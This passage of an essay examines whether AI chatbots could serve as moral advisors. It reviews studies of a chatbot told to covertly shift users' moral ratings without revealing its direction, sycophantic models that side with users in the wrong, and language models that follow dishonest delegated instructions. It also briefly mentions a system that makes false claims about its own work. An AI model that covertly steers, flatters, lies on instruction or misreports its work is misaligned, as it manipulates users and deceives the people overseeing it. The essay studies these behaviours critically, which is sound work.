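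The questioner leaves the whole judgement to Priya, so she might still hide the fault and just have better arguments for doing so. Lara accepts this kind of risk because he wants to make people better at deciding for themselves. He also admits that only people who already see some value in examining their lives will put up with the questions. Priya's manager, who would prefer not to think about the fault, is probably not one of them.

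Lara says the questioner would be neutral about values and insist only on good reasoning. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, observe that the questioner would also assess whether a user's judgement was ethically plausible, which seems to require moral values. The choice of questions is not quite neutral either, since a question about customers draws Priya's attention to them and away from her manager.

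The designs also differ in whether they improve Priya or only help her. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) discuss the distinction between an enhancement, which alters a person's own functioning, and a useful tool. A calculator gives its user the right answer without making him better at arithmetic. The first two designs look like tools, because Priya would judge no better than before if they broke down. The questioner might enhance her judgement if she kept the habits it taught her. None of the three has to make her care more about anyone, so none is a moral enhancement by Persson and Savulescu's narrow definition. A tool might still be enough to avert a disaster if engineers used it.

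### How well language models do as moral assistants

Galatolo and colleagues built a test called AMAeval to measure how well language models could assist with moral decisions. It concentrates on two steps of reasoning. First, the model turns an abstract value into a precept for a particular case. In one scenario, a doctor's terminally ill patient wants help to die, and the value of sanctity leads to the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. Second, the model judges whether an action and its consequences satisfy the precept. The second step is close to ordinary deduction, but the first takes more judgement because many different precepts could express the same value.

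The researchers used OpenAI's models to write scenarios and sample arguments, and people with at least graduate-level education rated the arguments. Eighteen openly available language models then rated the same arguments and wrote arguments of their own. A separate model, trained on the human ratings, marked what they wrote. The overall score is:

Score = ½*F* + ½*A* − 10 × (*E* ÷ 1.5)

*F* measures how well a model's ratings matched the human ones (as an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy), and *A* is the percentage of the model's own arguments that the marking model accepted. *E* is the model's average error, in points, when rating arguments about the first step. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, scored about 62, with an *F* of 52.2, an *A* of 83.4 and an *E* of 0.84. A version of Google's Gemma 3 scored slightly lower, and the smallest Llama model came last with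 24.5. The marking model accepted 97 per cent of the Qwen model's arguments on the second step but only 70 per cent on the first, so a model that applies a rule well may be much worse at working out which rule fits the case.

These marks are rough, since the marking model agreed with the human judges on only 75 per cent of the arguments used to check it. The test also left out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice today probably use one of these untested kinds of model. Galatolo and colleagues also assumed that models can identify a person's options and the likely consequences, which might be what Priya most needs help with.

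The test's largest omission is that it involved no users, so it cannot show whether people judge or behave better after consulting a model. A better test would resemble the ideal trial of a moral pill. Researchers could give some engineers a Socratic questioner and others an ordinary chatbot, then count the real faults each group reported over the next year.

### Five-minute conversations about right and wrong

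There is more evidence that chatbots can change moral judgements than that they can improve them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly.

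After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the wrong and tried to change the rating. In the other four, the control rounds, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the wrong again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

The chatbot had instructions to lower a person's rating if it started above 5 and raise it if it started below 5. If the first rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot was also instructed to influence the rating "subtly" and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

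| Condition | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often measure such changes with Cohen's *d*, which compares them with the spread of the data, and usually call 0.8 a large effect. The shift towards leniency had a *d* of 0.83 straight after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness, the figures were 1.58 and 2.27, although the paper's abstract gives the later figure as 2.07. The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

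Some of the lasting change may not be due to the chatbot. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one nearer the middle next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Since the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle, this effect could be mistaken for persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this by dividing the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group had moved significantly straight after the conversations, so the immediate effect looks real. But the high control ratings also fell over the next two weeks, although nobody had argued against them. The researchers do not directly compare the full two-week change between conditions for ratings that started at similar levels, so it is unclear how much of the persuasion lasted.

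The neutral conversations in the control condition also make it hard to say what caused the immediate effect. Those conversations did not discuss the wrongs, so some of the difference could come from spending five minutes thinking about a case, whichever judgment the chatbot encouraged.

A chatbot can change a judgement without improving it. Suppose one participant gave a 7 to a teacher who hit a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler, and another gave a 3. The chatbot would have pushed the first rating down and the second up, whichever was right.

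Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude that they were unaware of its influence. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. But participants could easily have missed the influence. The instructions described the chatbot as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" that should restate the user's reasons, offer comparisons and end each reply with a question, much as a Socratic questioner would. Priya could not tell from the conversation alone whether such a system was helping her think or leading her to a conclusion its maker had chosen.

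The same persuasive power can do good. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 talk to people who believed in conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Chatbots might likewise correct some of the false beliefs about climate science that Buchanan and Powell blame for opposition to climate measures. But the conversations about conspiracy theories involved claims that could be checked. Checking facts can't settle how much Priya owes her manager, so it is much harder to know which way a chatbot should push her.

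### When AI makes conduct worse

Ordinary chatbots can influence people's conduct without any secret instructions, because many of them flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

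Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with imaginary conflicts, this willingness was 28 and 21 per cent lower with flattery. Flattery had about the same effect whether people thought the reply came from an AI system or a person.

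The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised. They also compared one chatbot with another, so they do not show that talking to a chatbot is worse than talking to nobody. The results are partly encouraging, because people were more willing to apologise after talking to a candid chatbot than after talking to a flattering one. But people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that made its chatbot more candid might therefore lose customers to less scrupulous rivals, much as cooperators lose ground to selfish people in Ao and Wu's model.

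AI can also make people behave worse without changing their moral judgement, by letting them delegate dishonest acts. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in which people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only about 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to ask it to lie. Language models also obeyed openly dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. Specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it.

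The sums of money were small, and people may take more care when a lie could injure someone. But office workers face similar temptations, and a chatbot that gives excellent moral advice could still make it easier to give in to them. Priya's manager might be ashamed to ask a colleague to falsify the safety report, but not to ask an AI system to write one that will get the product approved.

### Influence without compulsion

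According to Teng and colleagues, ChatGPT has an estimated 900 million weekly users, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 150 million. Their experiment used a Doubao model, which they made persuasive with written instructions alone. A few companies might therefore be able to influence the moral judgements of a large part of humanity without using drugs or legislation.

Using AI systems to make people morally better would help with some dangers much more than others. Chatbots reach so many voters that they could conceivably tip a close vote on a carbon tax. Someone planning to start an epidemic can ignore moral advice or use a model without safeguards. Engineers and executives at AI companies are a more promising audience, because there are few of them and they use AI systems constantly in their work.

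People who install a moral advisor have agreed to receive moral advice, unlike people who ask a chatbot to improve an email. If the company behind the chatbot had secretly instructed it to make its users more altruistic, that would be covert enhancement, and most of the objections to putting a drug in the water supply would apply. Yet a chatbot that discusses personal problems cannot avoid having some influence, because when a user asks what to do, even a plain list of considerations has to put some of them first.

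Companies can at least publish the values they train their models to follow and avoid secretly steering users. But openness may protect users less than one would hope. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

Somebody also has to choose the values. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that engineers still decide which values their products follow and how to train them to do so. Giubilini and Savulescu would consult a pool of moral experts, and Galatolo and colleagues would accept values from "the relevant moral authorities", but someone must then choose the experts or the authorities. Leaving the choice to users does not fully solve the problem either. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* argues that people's values change often and that people do not always recognise their own values.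 A variety of advisors would offer some protection, because one company's mistake would not spread to everyone.

The companies also have interests of their own. Erler and Müller warn that a manufacturer might program an advisor to nudge users towards choices that benefit the manufacturer. If Priya's employer had made her advisor, the advisor would be helping her decide whether to report a fault in its own maker's product. Erler and Müller suggest that independent bodies could certify advisors, and that an advisor should always give detailed reasons for its recommendations. Certification would be most useful if inspectors tested advisors on cases like Priya's, where honest advice would cost the manufacturer money.

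Users might also become dependent on their advisors. There is little direct evidence about this for moral judgement, but a study of doctors gives some cause for concern. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in about 22 per cent when they worked without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain the fall. If moral skills fade in the same way, even an advisor that gives good advice might not help Priya, because she has to notice that the fault raises a moral question before she can ask about it.

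### Using AI to make people fit for AI

If people are not yet good enough to handle powerful AI, it seems odd to try to improve them with AI that they have built. An AI advisor meant to make careless companies more conscientious, for example, would probably come from one of those companies. Nobody could safely rely on the advisor unless its makers knew how to give an AI system reliably good values, and if they knew that, they would already have solved much of the problem that made better people necessary.

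This circularity is less serious for an advisor with modest abilities. A program that explains safety rules and asks Priya awkward questions cannot take over the internet, and she can ignore it if its advice is bad. People regularly use imperfect tools to make better ones. A limited advisor might help engineers test the next system more carefully before they rely on it for anything more important.

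Checking the advisor's answers is the difficult part. Unlike a moral drug, an advisor stays outside its user, so she can examine its answers without examining herself. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as an advantage but admit it does not fully solve the problem, because she would judge the answers by the same principles she gave the advisor. The experiment in Hong Kong suggests a further difficulty. If a chatbot can shift someone's judgement in five minutes, a person who has consulted one for years may be judging it by standards she learned from it. People who have never used the advisor could assess it instead, but they will be hard to find if almost everyone uses the same few chatbots.

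The circularity is most dangerous with AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Engineers might take moral advice from the same system they were supposed to restrain, and trust it because its advice had been good before. The system Priya was testing sometimes made false claims about its own work, so it would be a poor source of advice on whether to report the fault.
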